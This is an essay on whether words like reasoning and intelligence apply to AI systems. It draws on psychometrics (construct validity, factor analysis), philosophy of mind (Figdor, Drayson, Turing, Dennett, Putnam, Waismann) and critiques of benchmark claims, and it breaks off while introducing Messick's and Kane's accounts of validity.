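# When Psychological Traits Such as Reasoning and Creativity Can Be Attributed to AI Systems

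## Traits, tests and scores: the ideas needed

Psychologists describe people by traits such as reasoning ability, intelligence, creativity and personality. They developed their tests of these traits on people and learned what the scores mean by comparing people with one another. Developers, researchers and journalists now apply the same words to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, often because a system has done well on a test. Whether the words have a definite meaning when applied to AI, and what evidence would justify applying them, are open questions. Philosophers of mind and language, psychologists who study measurement, and computer scientists who evaluate AI have all worked on them.

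People who say "this model reasons well" have usually inferred it directly from a test score, such as 90% on a set of mathematics problems. The claim conflates five things: the everyday word "reasons"; reasoning ability as a psychological theory describes it, which is narrower and more exact; the test; the score on the test; and the attribution, which is the statement that this particular system has the ability. A person can accept the score without accepting the attribution.

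*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks down GSM8K, a well-known set of grade-school mathematics word problems, in much this way. The test is meant to measure "multi-step mathematical reasoning", the task is to write a short answer to each problem, and an answer earns credit only if it exactly matches the stored one. The conclusions researchers draw from the total score are a separate matter. The paper's scheme leaves out the everyday word, but that word does a good deal of harm in practice because it is often the only part that reaches the public. Someone who hears that a model "reasons well" may expect it to spot the flaw in a contract dispute, but school arithmetic is weak evidence that it can.

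### Models and benchmarks

The "model" in the claim is normally a language model, which is a neural network that developers train to predict the next word in a text. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) recounts how developers found that bigger networks, more text and more computation steadily improved the predictions. The same models also got better at summarising, translating and answering questions. Developers usually train the network further to follow instructions and solve problems. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes how, for the systems developers sell as "reasoning models", this training includes practice at writing out intermediate steps, with rewards for final answers that a program can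 check.

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), distinguishes the bare model from its harness, the computer code around it that writes its prompts, stores its notes and runs its tools. A model may have a capacity with its harness that it lacks alone. In the book's example, models that had failed to coordinate in the cooperative card game Hanabi played reasonably well after researchers added explicit steps for reasoning and checking. So the statement "this model reasons well" may be true only if "model" includes the harness.

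A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks are public, so anyone can rerun them, which is an advantage over comparing impressions of a chatbot. But Kearns complains that researchers tend to report results as if a benchmark score and a capability were the same thing. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences. Of these, 18.5% targeted reasoning. Most of the articles presenting them (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark measured what it was named for.

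### Constructs and latent variables

We can't observe a person's reasoning ability directly, as we can their height. Psychologists call such a trait a construct, which Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, defined as "some postulated attribute of people, assumed to be reflected in test performance". To say that someone has the attribute is to predict, with some stated probability, how that person will act in certain situations. Because the definition refers to people, applying a construct to a machine extends it.

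A single score can reflect several constructs. Cronbach and Meehl ask whether a test called "interpretation of data" measures quantitative reasoning, reading ability or "response sets", which are habits of answering that have little to do with a question's content, such as a tendency to choose "agree". A student may get the same low mark by reasoning poorly or by reading slowly. Construct validity is the degree to which theory and evidence support one such interpretation of a score over the alternatives.

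Statisticians represent an unseen trait as a latent variable. Suppose a psychologist gives a thousand adults a thirty-item reasoning test that asks them to continue number series, complete patterns and draw conclusions from premises. People who get the number series right will also tend to get the patterns right, although neither answer helps with the other. One possible explanation is that each person has some level of a single unobserved quantity, the latent variable, and that a higher level raises the chance of a correct answer on every item. If this is correct, answers to different items are uncorrelated among people at the same level, and the remaining differences come from luck, tiredness and oddities in the wording of particular items.

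The latent variable is distinct from the construct, though the two are easily confused. The variable is a term in an equation, and the equation would fit just as well if the thousand adults differed in reading speed instead of reasoning ability. Calling the variable "reasoning ability" is an interpretation, which the psychologist has to defend with evidence from outside the test.

### Factor analysis on a small table

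Factor analysis applies the same idea to whole tests. It is a family of methods for explaining the correlations among many scores with a few latent variables, called factors. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Here are invented correlations among four tests taken by a large group of people.

| | Number series | Verbal analogies | Pattern puzzles | Syllogisms |
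|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number series | 1 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Verbal analogies | 0.72 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.63 | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 |
| Syllogisms | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 |

Every correlation is positive, so people who do well on one test tend to do well on the others. The simplest model has one factor and treats a person's score on a test as x = λf + e, where f is the person's level on the factor, λ (the loading) is how strongly that test depends on the factor, and e is everything else, including skills specific to that test and error. If the scores and the factor all have mean 0 and variance 1, and the e terms are uncorrelated with the factor and with each other, then the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings.

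This is enough to calculate the loadings from the correlations. Multiplying the correlations of number series with verbal analogies and with pattern puzzles, then dividing by the correlation between those two, gives 0.72 × 0.63 / 0.56 = 0.81. The other loadings cancel, so 0.81 is the square of the loading for number series, and the loading is 0.9. Dividing the correlations in the top row by 0.9 gives loadings of 0.8 for verbal analogies, 0.7 for pattern puzzles and 0.6 for syllogisms. The two unused correlations serve as a check. The model predicts 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 for analogies with syllogisms and 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 for puzzles with syllogisms, and both match the table. Each squared loading is the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for, which is 81% for number series but only 36% for syllogisms.

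Real data never fit this neatly, so a computer finds the loadings that come closest. Sometimes one factor is not enough. If analogies and syllogisms had correlated at 0.70, the single factor would have fit that correlation badly, and a researcher might have added a second factor for skill with words. In an exploratory analysis, the computer estimates every loading. In a confirmatory analysis, the researcher decides beforehand which tests should depend on which factors and sets the other loadings to zero, so a poor fit would count against the theory.

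In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman reported a table of test correlations that were all positive. He explained them by a general factor, a single latent variable on which every test in the battery loads positively. Marsman and Rhemtulla (2022), in *Guest Editors’ Introduction to The Special Issue “Network Psychometrics in Action”*, say his basic idea went unchallenged for almost a century. But even if a one-factor model fits the correlations well, that does not prove they have a single cause. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* compares Spearman's account with two others that yield the same pattern. In one, each test draws on many small processes, some shared with other tests. In the other, separate abilities strengthen one another as a child grows up.

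Factor analysis describes how the members of a population differ, not what happens inside any one of them. Kearns doubts that language models even form a population in the required sense. Companies may release only the models that do well in internal trials, the set of available models changes quickly, and model size affects most scores so strongly that an apparent "ability" factor may reflect little more than the number of parameters.

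### Three questions about one claim

People who reject "this model reasons well" often talk past one another, because there are three different things they might be denying.

Some people may deny that a concept such as reasoning applies to AI models at all. On that view, a model reasons neither well nor badly, much as a prime number is neither heavy nor light. Test scores, whether high or low, cannot settle the question, and neither can a better model of the same kind. The argument has to rest on what the word or the theory requires, such as a body or a point of view.

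Critics may instead deny that the test measures reasoning in AI systems, perhaps because the answers were in the training text. If they are right, the score is not evidence that the system reasons. The claim may still be true, but settling it would take a better test. Or critics may accept that the concept of reasoning applies to AI systems and that the test measures it, but deny that this system has the trait, or has much of it. This is an ordinary negative finding, like those psychologists routinely report about people, and it may not hold for later models.

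When a model does well on one test of reasoning and badly on another, it can be hard to tell which test fails to measure reasoning. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models with strong benchmark records struggled with tasks in constructed languages. One was Llama-3-70B, an older Meta model that had scored 81.3% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of multi-step reasoning tasks, and 93.0% on a set of difficult grade-school science questions. The researchers conclude that benchmarks do not necessarily measure what they are supposed to measure. They reject the alternative, that their own tasks call for some other ability, because they hold that much of what people call reasoning requires abstraction that is sensitive to meaning. That is an assumption about what counts as reasoning, and a critic with a narrower idea of it could accept all the results and keep using the old benchmarks.

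The same ambiguity applies to much stronger results. In 2025 language models reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Kearns observes that if a human contestant performed this well, we would call the ability behind it mathematical reasoning. He asks whether the models have the same ability, which is a hard question even if we accept the results.

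### Boring's definition and Turing's game

Two writers tried early on to get round these difficulties by tying the disputed word to something observable. In 1923 the American psychologist Edwin Boring wrote in *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* that "intelligence is what the tests test". The US Army had recently tested recruits in bulk, and the results had caused a public quarrel. In *The Mystery Of The "A" Men*, the journalist Walter Lippmann (1922) had warned that an intelligence test is not a measure like a ruler or a pair of scales, since people know how to isolate length and weight in soldiers, bricks or chlorine molecules. Boring's article was not a reply to Lippmann, but it does give a sort of answer, because if intelligence means the capacity to do well on the tests, there is no further quantity that the tests could fail to measure.

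Boring's definition let him discuss intelligence using data. For example, people keep roughly the same rank from one test to the next, whatever intelligence turns out to be. He knew the definition gave up most of the word's ordinary meaning. He called it narrow, wished psychologists had picked a more technical term, and meant to keep it only until further observation allowed a broader one. Some competent army surgeons scored low, but he saw no paradox in this because the tests did not measure the special knowledge and skill that surgery requires.

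Boring held that a maze or puzzle-box does not count as an intelligence test for animals unless correlations first connect it with the common factor in the human tests. He would presumably have required the same of an AI benchmark. People who quote his slogan tend to miss this strictness about new kinds of test-taker, because the slogan by itself would seem to make anything with a high score intelligent.

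By contrast, the British mathematician Alan Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, replaced the question "can machines think?" with one about a game, which avoids the disputed word "think". He refused to answer the original question by studying how people use "machine" and "think", since an opinion poll could then decide it. In the game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. A machine then takes the man's part, and the new question is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before.

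One attraction of the game is that the interrogator cannot see or hear the players, so a machine is not penalized for lacking a human body. Another is that the interrogator can ask about almost anything, from sonnets to chess endings. The game also holds machines and people to the same standard. Turing answered the objection that a real thinker must feel something by saying that nobody can check this in other people either, and that we rely on a "polite convention that everyone thinks".

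Turing's imitation game can't settle whether a machine that loses can think. Such a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" and replied only that it need not trouble us if some machine does play well. He also set aside the original question, whether machines can think, as "too meaningless to deserve discussion", although he expected that by the end of the twentieth century people would talk of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted. He did not discuss whether this change in usage would show anything about machines or only about the word "thinking".

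Turing's worry about the unfamiliar thinker concerns one of two opposite errors that recur in this subject. Millière and Rathkopf call it anthropocentric bias, which means denying that a system has a trait only because it fails or succeeds in a way that humans do not. The opposite error, anthropomorphic bias, is crediting a system with a human trait without adequate evidence.

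## Whether psychological words keep their meaning outside humans

It is hard to call an attribution anthropomorphic or anthropocentric without some idea of what the psychological word means when applied to something nonhuman. Biologists faced this problem long before the debate about chatbots. They write that neurons prefer certain inputs, fruit flies make decisions and bacteria communicate, and philosophers disagree about how to interpret these claims.

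### Five readings of one sentence

A neuroscientist might write "this neuron prefers vertical bars" about a cell that fires most when a vertical bar appears. The sentence could be literally true in the same sense as "this child prefers chocolate". It could be literal in a new technical sense, where "prefers" means only "fires most in response to". It could be a figure of speech, like saying that a car refuses to start. It could be false, because the word has its usual meaning and neurons have no preferences. Or there may be no definite answer, because the way people have used "prefers" doesn't settle the case.

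García Rodríguez (2020), in *Cognition beyond the human domain*, arranges most of these options as a series of questions: whether the sentence is meaningful, whether it is literal, and whether the word picks out the same property as it does in people. The neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker answer no to the first question. They hold that "the brain decides" breaks the rules for using "decides", so it is nonsense rather than false. Fred Adams, by contrast, accepts that the biologists' claim that "plants decide" is meaningful but thinks it is false. As Segundo-Ortin and Calvo report in *Are plants cognitive?*, a reply to him, he thinks that plants and bacteria respond inflexibly to the here and now and therefore have no cognition.

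"This model reasons well" can be read in more than one way. If a developer means that the model writes out intermediate steps and a critic means that it grasps why a conclusion follows, they can disagree about whether the sentence is true and both be right.

### Figdor's literalism

The philosopher Carrie Figdor defends the first reading, which she calls literalism. *On the proper domain of psychological predicates* (Figdor, 2014) starts from sentences in peer-reviewed papers. One reports that four-month-olds prefer looking at moving displays that resemble a person walking, and another that a "resonator" neuron prefers inputs at frequencies that match its own oscillations. Scientists have written like this for decades in otherwise plain accounts of results, and Figdor thinks the burden of proof falls on anyone who wants to read such sentences non-literally.

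Some verbs literally apply to only one kind of subject. Only dancers literally pirouette, so "the earth pirouetted around the sun" is a metaphor, but planets and dancers both literally rotate. Figdor argues from linguistic data that "prefer" and "decide" behave like "rotate", whereas they should behave like "pirouette" if they literally applied only to people. Verbs also often stay literal when their subject is metaphorical. When a man says of his muddy child "our piglet is getting dirty", "piglet" is a metaphor, but the child is literally getting dirty.

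That shows at most that the words can extend beyond humans. Figdor's evidence that "decide" refers to something in a fly comes from mathematical models. In *2. The Evidence*, a post about her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind*, she explains that a mathematical model consists of equations and a construal, which states what the symbols stand for. The Lotka-Volterra equations began as a model of predatory fish and their prey in the Adriatic, and researchers have since applied them to foxes and rabbits, and to wages and jobs. Scientists choose where to try a model, but whether it fits depends on the system they are modeling.

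Figdor's main example is Roger Ratcliff's drift-diffusion model of simple choices, which he developed from data on people, such as students pressing a key for "same" or "different". The model treats a choice as the gradual build-up of noisy evidence. In its simplest form, the total starts at 0, drifts towards the right answer at an average rate v, and fluctuates at random with strength s. The person answers when the total reaches a (right) or −a (wrong). It follows that

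- the chance of a right answer is 1 / (1 + e^(−2av/s²));
- the average decision time is (a/v) × tanh(av/s²), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent.

When a, v and s all equal 1, in arbitrary units, the person is right 88% of the time and takes 0.76 units of time. A more cautious person, with a = 2, is right 98% of the time but takes 1.93 units. If the task gets harder and v falls to 0.5, the first person is right only 73% of the time and takes 0.92 units. The observed response time also includes the time needed to see the stimulus and press the key.

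In 2014, DasGupta and colleagues applied the model to fruit flies that had to choose between two concentrations of an odour. The flies slowed down and made more mistakes when the concentrations were more alike, as the model predicts. Flies with a mutation in FoxP, a gene associated in humans with motor and speech disorders, took longer than normal flies to make decisions of similar accuracy.

Figdor argues from this fit to her conclusion by adapting an old argument for the existence of other minds. My choices come from decision-making processes, and a model of those processes also fits other people's choices. Either terms such as "decision time" mean the same for them as for me, or I am unique and the terms need another reading for everyone else. The first option is better because it explains all the cases at once. Someone who accepts this argument for other people needs a reason to reject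 it for flies. Pointing out that flies aren't human doesn't provide one, because the question is whether the terms keep their meaning outside humans.

Figdor's literalism is the thesis that the biologists' sentences are literal, with the same reference for humans and non-humans. It is weaker than it sounds in one respect, since she allows in *3. Literalism (Expanded Somewhat)* that the sentences might all be false. It is also ambitious. In *1. The Problem*, she compares the present to when the periodic table changed people's concepts of physical substances. Chemists replaced people who judged by colour in determining what counts as gold, and she expects scientists to determine what counts as deciding. She sees no barrier in principle to artificial systems, and suggests that advances in AI may end the present restriction to living things. However, her kind of evidence is a more demanding test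 than most benchmarks, because the drift-diffusion model relates speed, accuracy and difficulty and can fail to fit, whereas a percentage of correct answers has no such structure.

### Traffic flows, but it is not liquid

Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, asks why the fit of the drift-diffusion model to flies' behaviour should make flies decision-makers. Equations from fluid dynamics predict the flow of cars on a motorway, because flow and density vary together in traffic much as they do in liquids, but nobody infers that traffic is liquid. Drayson adds that the drift-diffusion model is not even evidence that people make decisions, because psychologists built it on the assumption that people do. Its success is instead evidence about how people decide.

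Figdor's point about verbs suggests that flies may decide in the way that traffic flows. Traffic literally flows, though it isn't a liquid, and Drayson herself writes of its rate of flow. But on this view, saying that a fly decides implies little about what else it can do. We don't expect traffic to be wet because it flows, and we shouldn't expect a fly to weigh its goals or regret its choice because it accumulates evidence up to a threshold.

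Drayson also gives evidence against saying that flies decide: nobody has successfully applied two other kinds of decision model to them. In psychologists' models, a decision-maker formulates the problem, identifies a goal, retrieves options from memory and applies a rule to choose among them. Neuroscientists' models describe choice in particular areas of the brain. Figdor considers such models biased towards an idealised human thinker. Drayson replies that the drift-diffusion model also began with humans, and that the psychological models describe computational steps that something without a brain could carry out. Figdor concedes that if the drift-diffusion equations fitted a body of water, we would have legitimate scientific reasons to deny that the water decides. Drayson asks us to treat flies the same way, and I can't see that Figdor's principle about model fit rules this out.

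By Drayson's standard, an AI system could even have a stronger claim than a fly, because a program might fit the step-by-step models well.

Drayson's remaining complaint is that Figdor uses the model in two ways. Sometimes its fit is evidence that flies decide, and sometimes it fixes what "decides" refers to. If the word applies to whatever the model fits, then flies decide by definition and nobody has discovered anything about them. Drayson also doubts that the concept is changing, because philosophers' main theories of mind never reserved mental states for humans. Functionalism, which defines a mental state by what it does, is notorious for allowing that Martians and whole nations could have them. A theory is chauvinist, in Ned Block's term, if it denies a trait to creatures that have it, and too liberal if it attributes the trait to creatures that lack it. Drayson thinks Figdor worries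 only about chauvinism.

Machery (2020), in *What do plants and bacteria want?*, argues that most of these uses merely extend senses the words already had. He suggests that these senses may be behaviourist, meaning that they concern patterns of behaviour and imply nothing about an inner mental life. For example, long before scientists modelled neurons, gardeners said that azaleas prefer acid soil without revising the concept of preference.

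In *4. The Technical View, and Summing Up*, Figdor replies that behaviourist readings need a principled reason to treat flies differently from people. Literalism is compatible with behaviourism, provided that the behaviourism applies to everyone. In *Why literalism is still the best game in town* (2020), she concludes that the criticisms of Drayson and Machery leave her view stronger. Her demand for a principled reason works well against someone who says that only humans have "real" preferences. It works less well against Machery, because an older behavioural sense can apply to humans too. Infants who "prefer" a walking figure may just look at it for longer. "Prefer" would then mean the same for infants and neurons, as Figdor says, but only because it would mean very little in both cases.

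García Rodríguez thinks Figdor's argument assumes what it should prove. He imagines the last living human among automata that look and act like people but have no minds. The survivor wrongly concludes that they have minds like his, because that is the simplest explanation of their behaviour. Simplicity can help us work out what a creature with a mind is thinking, but it can't establish that the creature has one. According to García Rodríguez's *Reply to Figdor* (2020), she answered that her case rests mainly on scientific practice, and that extending a model to flies is the same thing as treating them as deciders. He replied that scientists may take this for granted in their work, but that philosophers may not do so when they are asking whether the words apply to flies.

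Despite their disagreement, Figdor accepts García Rodríguez's proposal that mental categories work by family resemblance: members share some features from an open-ended list, but no feature is common to all. For example, blackcurrants are fruits although they taste sharp, and so are cucumbers although they are not eaten as dessert. García Rodríguez's list for cognition includes flexible behaviour, fit with mathematical models, conscious feeling and conceptual content. Humans have all of these, and neurons have only some. Figdor also rejects the idea that each trait has a hidden essence. Schwitzgebel (2020), in *Against the mind package view of minds*, likewise denies that a creature must have every mental property or none. If so, a language model might reason without feeling anything. But a list with no required features and no minimum number leaves many cases open, likely including language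 models.

### When past usage runs out

In section 281 of *Philosophical Investigations*, Wittgenstein remarks that we can say only of a living human being, and of what resembles or behaves like one, that it sees, is blind, or is conscious. He makes much the same remark about thinking elsewhere in the book. He does not say how close the resemblance must be, or in what respects, so these remarks need not rule out thinking machines, though readers sometimes take them to. A language model resembles a person closely in conversation but hardly at all in bodily activities such as eating. The word "living" does not draw a sharp line either. In a remark from a later collection, used as the epigraph to *Wittgenstein and the Aesthetic Robot's Handicap* (Friedland, 2005), Wittgenstein wrote that the concept of a living being is as indeterminate as that of a language.

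In 1945 Friedrich Waismann, who had worked with Wittgenstein, gave a general account of such cases under the name "open texture". We define a word by contrast with the alternatives we have met, so we may later meet something we never thought to exclude. Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart* lists some of his examples, including a gigantic cat and radioactive gold. If a creature looked and purred like a cat but then grew to an enormous size, we would not know whether to call it an extraordinary cat or a new species, even though the definition of "cat" had worked well until then. Open texture differs from the vagueness of "bald", a word that everybody already knows has borderline cases. *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) notes that Waismann attributed open texture to most empirical concepts but not all.

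*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticizes Waismann for blurring questions about meaning with questions about knowledge. We may hesitate to say that a model reasons because we don't know how it produces its answers, and research could remove that doubt. But open texture in the strict sense would remain even if we knew everything about the mechanism.

*The Indeterminacy of Plant Consciousness* adopts the philosopher Mark Wilson's conclusion that in 1600 "weighs two pounds" did not refer determinately to a mass or to a gravitational force. The two went together on earth, so speakers had no occasion to choose between them. Nobody knew then that on the moon, where gravity is weaker, a spring scale would show a smaller reading while a beam balance would show the same one. The word "reasons" may be similar. In people, solving hard problems goes together with understanding the solution,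 caring whether it is right and being able to use it elsewhere. If machines have some of these traits without the others, past usage may not settle which of them the word referred to.

Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, reaches a similar conclusion by imagining a community of robots that speak English and develop theories but don't know how they were made. A robot says "it looks red" whenever one of its internal switches, flip-flop 72, is on. Centuries later, robot scientists discover the switch, and robot philosophers argue about whether seeing red is identical with having it on. Every argument in the human debate about mind and body has a counterpart in theirs. Putnam also rejects the view that knowing is just a disposition to behave in certain ways. A person who knows the answer to a question gives it only if she wants to and isn't confused, and wanting also depends on what she knows. Psychological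 states therefore have to be described partly through their relations to each other. A robot could have internal states related in this way, so its "knowing" would play the same role as knowing does in us.

Putnam says that whether the robot would literally know something, rather than "know" it in quotation marks, is "what we have to decide". He concluded that we must decide whether such a robot is conscious, because no discovery about it would settle the question. He stipulates that his robots satisfy the same psychological theory as humans, which makes them much more like us than present language models are. We still have a great deal to discover about an actual model before we need to make that decision.

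### Whether any decision will do

Putnam and Berk both treat a question that past usage leaves open as one that people can answer well or badly. Putnam preferred to count the robots as conscious, because he thought that refusing them over what their bodies are made of would be as silly as discriminating by skin colour. Berk (2022), in *Putnam's Problem of the Robot and Extended Minds*, objects that extending the category of consciousness in this way would make it unintelligible.

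Wilson tells a story in which people choose how to extend a word without noticing that they have made a choice. Some islanders who have never seen an aircraft watch one land and call it a great silver bird. If they had first found it in the jungle with people living inside, they would have called it a great silver house. Either way, they would have felt that they were just applying an old word correctly. Most people first met language models as partners in a typed conversation, which makes words such as "thinks" come easily. If the first products had been silent tools for filling in forms, people might have described them differently. So the fact that a use feels natural is poor evidence that it is the best one.

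The physicists' treatment of "weighs" is a better precedent. They could have kept the word for either mass or force, as long as they used a different word for the other. Using one word for both would have led to false predictions on the moon. Likewise, people may decide whether "reasoning" requires understanding, but their choice doesn't determine whether a system that solves familiar problems will also solve unfamiliar ones.

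Conceptual engineering is the deliberate assessment and revision of concepts. Rudolf Carnap described one version, called explication, in 1950. He required the new concept to be similar enough to the old one to be used in its place, more exact, useful for stating general laws, and as simple as the other requirements allow. His example was the zoologists' concept of fish, which excludes whales and supports many more generalisations than "animal that lives in water". The usual objection, which Peter Strawson pressed against Carnap, is that replacing a concept changes the subject. If someone asks whether a model reasons and a researcher answers with a new definition, the original question may remain unanswered. This objection is serious when the old question had an answer, but weaker when the old concept never settled the case.

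### Dennett's test: does the attribution predict?

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what a system, such as a chess program, will do. We can use its physics, which is hopeless in practice, or its design, which requires us to know the code. We can also assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and will choose a good move, a strategy Dennett called the intentional stance. On his view, a system that we can predict reliably and extensively in this way has beliefs and desires, and there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

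Dennett held that the patterns are there whether or not anybody looks for them, so attribution isn't a matter of taste. Martians who could calculate the path of every particle in a city would still miss something if they didn't see that one person was going home because another had promised dinner. Figdor points out that the intentional stance also can't support a distinction between real beliefs in humans and imitation ones elsewhere, since it interprets both in the same way.

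The main objection is that different mechanisms can support the same predictions. Block imagined a machine that looks up sensible replies in a table covering every conversation that could take place within an hour. An observer who treated it as an intelligent speaker would predict its behaviour well, but all the intelligence seems to belong to the people who wrote the table. Dennett's defenders can answer that nobody could build such a table, because there are far too many possible conversations, and that any real machine with such abilities would need a better internal organisation. This reply is sound for open-ended conversation but weaker for a benchmark of a few hundred questions, which a system could pass largely from memory.

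The objection also applies to very simple systems. We can predict a thermostat by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees, and Dennett was willing to credit it with very minimal beliefs. In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Jonathan Bennett denies that we can simply choose whether to describe thermostats and vending machines this way. He thinks mental explanations are at their best when they unite behaviour that no single mechanism explains. When one simple mechanism explains all of it, people naturally say "Oh, so that's all it was!" and withdraw the mental description. Bennett's point usefully supplements Dennett's view. Someone who says that a model reasons should be able to predict its answers to altered problems, including its mistakes, better than someone who says that it repeats familiar text.

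### Rich words and their disclaimers

Shevlin and Halina (2019), in *Apply rich psychological terms in AI with care*, say that some mental words cause little trouble in AI, including "memory" and "reinforcement", because their computational and psychological senses are clearly distinct, and "learning", because it is so broad. They worry about what they call rich psychological terms, such as "perception", "agency" and "theory of mind", which is the ability to attribute beliefs, goals and other mental states to others. Psychologists have argued since 1978 about whether chimpanzees have theory of mind, because an animal can pass many of the tests by following a rule about behaviour, such as "others look where they last saw the food". In 2018, Rabinowitz and colleagues built a neural network, ToMnet, that passed a false-belief test after training only on the behaviour of simulated agents. Shevlin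 and Halina say that psychologists would call this behaviour reading. They regard the result as important partly because it showed that a system can pass the traditional tests without attributing mental states.

Rich terms can also have moral implications. If a paper describes an "intrinsically motivated agent", a legislator may infer that the system has desires or bears responsibility. Shevlin and Halina suggest that new terms might sometimes be better, because a familiar word can obscure what is unusual about a machine. For example, readers would not learn from the word "perception" that the vision systems of 2019 beat people at some medical imaging tasks but could mistake a toaster for an emu.

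Polysemy, where one word has several related meanings, is usually harmless. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) call it strategic when a word conveys a rich everyday meaning to some readers, but its users can retreat to a narrow technical one if anyone objects. They criticize this practice, which they call "glosslighting". It need not involve an intention to deceive, since conferences, investors and newspapers reward the richer meaning whatever the researcher had in mind.

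One of their examples is the paper by Wei and colleagues that popularised chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. The paper leaves open whether the network is actually "reasoning", with the word in quotation marks, but its title states without them that the method elicits reasoning. Another paper uses words such as "thought" and "metacognition" and adds in a footnote that it implies no philosophical equivalence between humans and language models. Putnam (1982) made a similar complaint in *Machines with a Point of View*, a review of a book on computational psychology, where he noticed strong claims that came with "judicious disclaimers". Such disclaimers may be sincere, and Wei and colleagues were right that their experiments didn't settle the question. The problem is that far more people see the title than the caveat.

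### In defence of technical definitions

Physicists gave the everyday word "work" a technical definition, under which a person who stands still holding a heavy suitcase does no work on it. Nobody considers this deceptive, and the definition lets physicists calculate. Psychologists do something similar whenever they turn an everyday word into a construct. A rule against technical redefinition would therefore rule out much of science, and LaCroix and colleagues accept that "agent" has a legitimate technical history in computer science.

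The best argument for redefinition is that it can make a claim testable while keeping an important part of the old meaning. "Introspection" is a good example, although LaCroix and colleagues cite it as a case of bad redefinition. Some researchers say that a model introspects if it correctly reports a fact about itself that a stronger model cannot work out, even with access to the first model's training data. This definition leaves out conscious experience but keeps the idea that introspection gives a subject knowledge of itself that outsiders lack. A new word would hide this link to the old meaning. The definition also rules out the possibility that the model is only repeating what its training text says about models. The same argument can be made for redefining creativity so that it no longer requires an intention to create.

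The defence covers only conclusions that follow from the new definition, which readers can check by replacing the word with its definition. "This model reasons, so it will find the flaw in the contract" sounds plausible, but after the replacement it becomes "This model writes intermediate text before it answers, so it will find the flaw in the contract", which needs further evidence. LaCroix and colleagues could reply that most readers never make the substitution, and that researchers know this when they choose their titles. That is a good reason to keep the technical sense out of headlines and product announcements, where readers don't see the definition, but not a reason to avoid it in a paper that states the definition and keeps to it.

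## How a construct gets its definition and how a test of it is validated

Psychologists can rarely define a trait in one sentence, although a one-sentence definition can replace a word like "introspection". A theorist who studies hunger, for example, means more by the word than the hours since an animal last ate. She has to explain what hunger is as well as show that a test measures it. Psychologists have defended three main accounts of how to do this, and each requires different evidence for attributing a trait to a machine.

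### Meaning from a network of laws

Cronbach and Meehl explain their account with an imaginary test, X. Students' scores on X correlate 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed a psychology exam. A psychologist who only wants to predict sweating needs no other evidence. But if she says that X measures proneness to anxiety, a colleague can reply that it may measure academic ambition, since ambitious students also dread failure. So she collects other results. Scores on X correlate 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is, 0.55 with how much his thinking suffers when he is given painful electric shocks, and 0.68 with an established anxiety questionnaire. The scores hardly correlate with social class or career aims, which makes ambition an unlikely explanation.

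These results support her only because a theory of anxiety predicts them. Cronbach and Meehl call such a theory a nomological network, a system of strict or statistical laws that link constructs to each other and to things we can observe. On their account, we say what anxiety is by stating the laws in which it occurs, and researchers learn more about it by adding laws or making the existing ones more exact. Psychologists in 1955 had few such laws, so Cronbach and Meehl conceded that "we do not yet know precisely what anxiety is".

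Researchers can eventually use a good network to overrule the judgements they started from. People first got the idea of temperature from feeling that some things were hotter than others, and the mercury thermometer roughly agreed with touch. But it also gave more regular results than touch, such as nearly constant melting points, and physicists later worked out a theory that explained why. Similarly, psychologists first valued Alfred Binet's intelligence scale because it agreed with teachers' opinions of their pupils, but by 1955 they would trust an IQ of 135 over three teachers who called the child stupid. Researchers could likewise base an AI benchmark on users' impressions of which models reason well and later use it to correct those impressions, but only after confirming a comparable range of predictions.

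Cronbach and Meehl wrote about people, but their account could also apply to machines. Physicists measure the temperature of the sun and of a gas in a laboratory in different ways, but they call both "temperature" because one theory connects both procedures to the same quantity. Someone who attributes reasoning to language models would have to state a network for reasoning and show that the models' scores have the relations it predicts. Other people would also have to accept the network. If one psychologist counts only open assaults as aggression and another includes repressed hostility, the same evidence can convince the first that a test doesn't measure aggressiveness and the second that it does. Some disputes about whether models reason probably arise in the same way.

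Cronbach and Meehl also point out that a test whose scores rise with coaching can still be a valid measure of intellectual functioning if the coaching improves pupils' schoolwork too, but is a poor measure if only the scores improve. Developers who train a model on problems resembling a benchmark can run the same check by seeing whether the model also improves on other tasks.

### An argument from the score to its use

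In 1989 the American psychologist Samuel Messick defined validity as a judgement of how well evidence and theory support the inferences and actions that people base on a score. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, he objected that the traditional division of validity into separate types took too little account of the values implied by a score's meaning and the social consequences of its use. Michael Kane later made the approach more practical by asking test developers to set out each inference that leads from the test answers to the proposed use of the score, and then check whether it holds.

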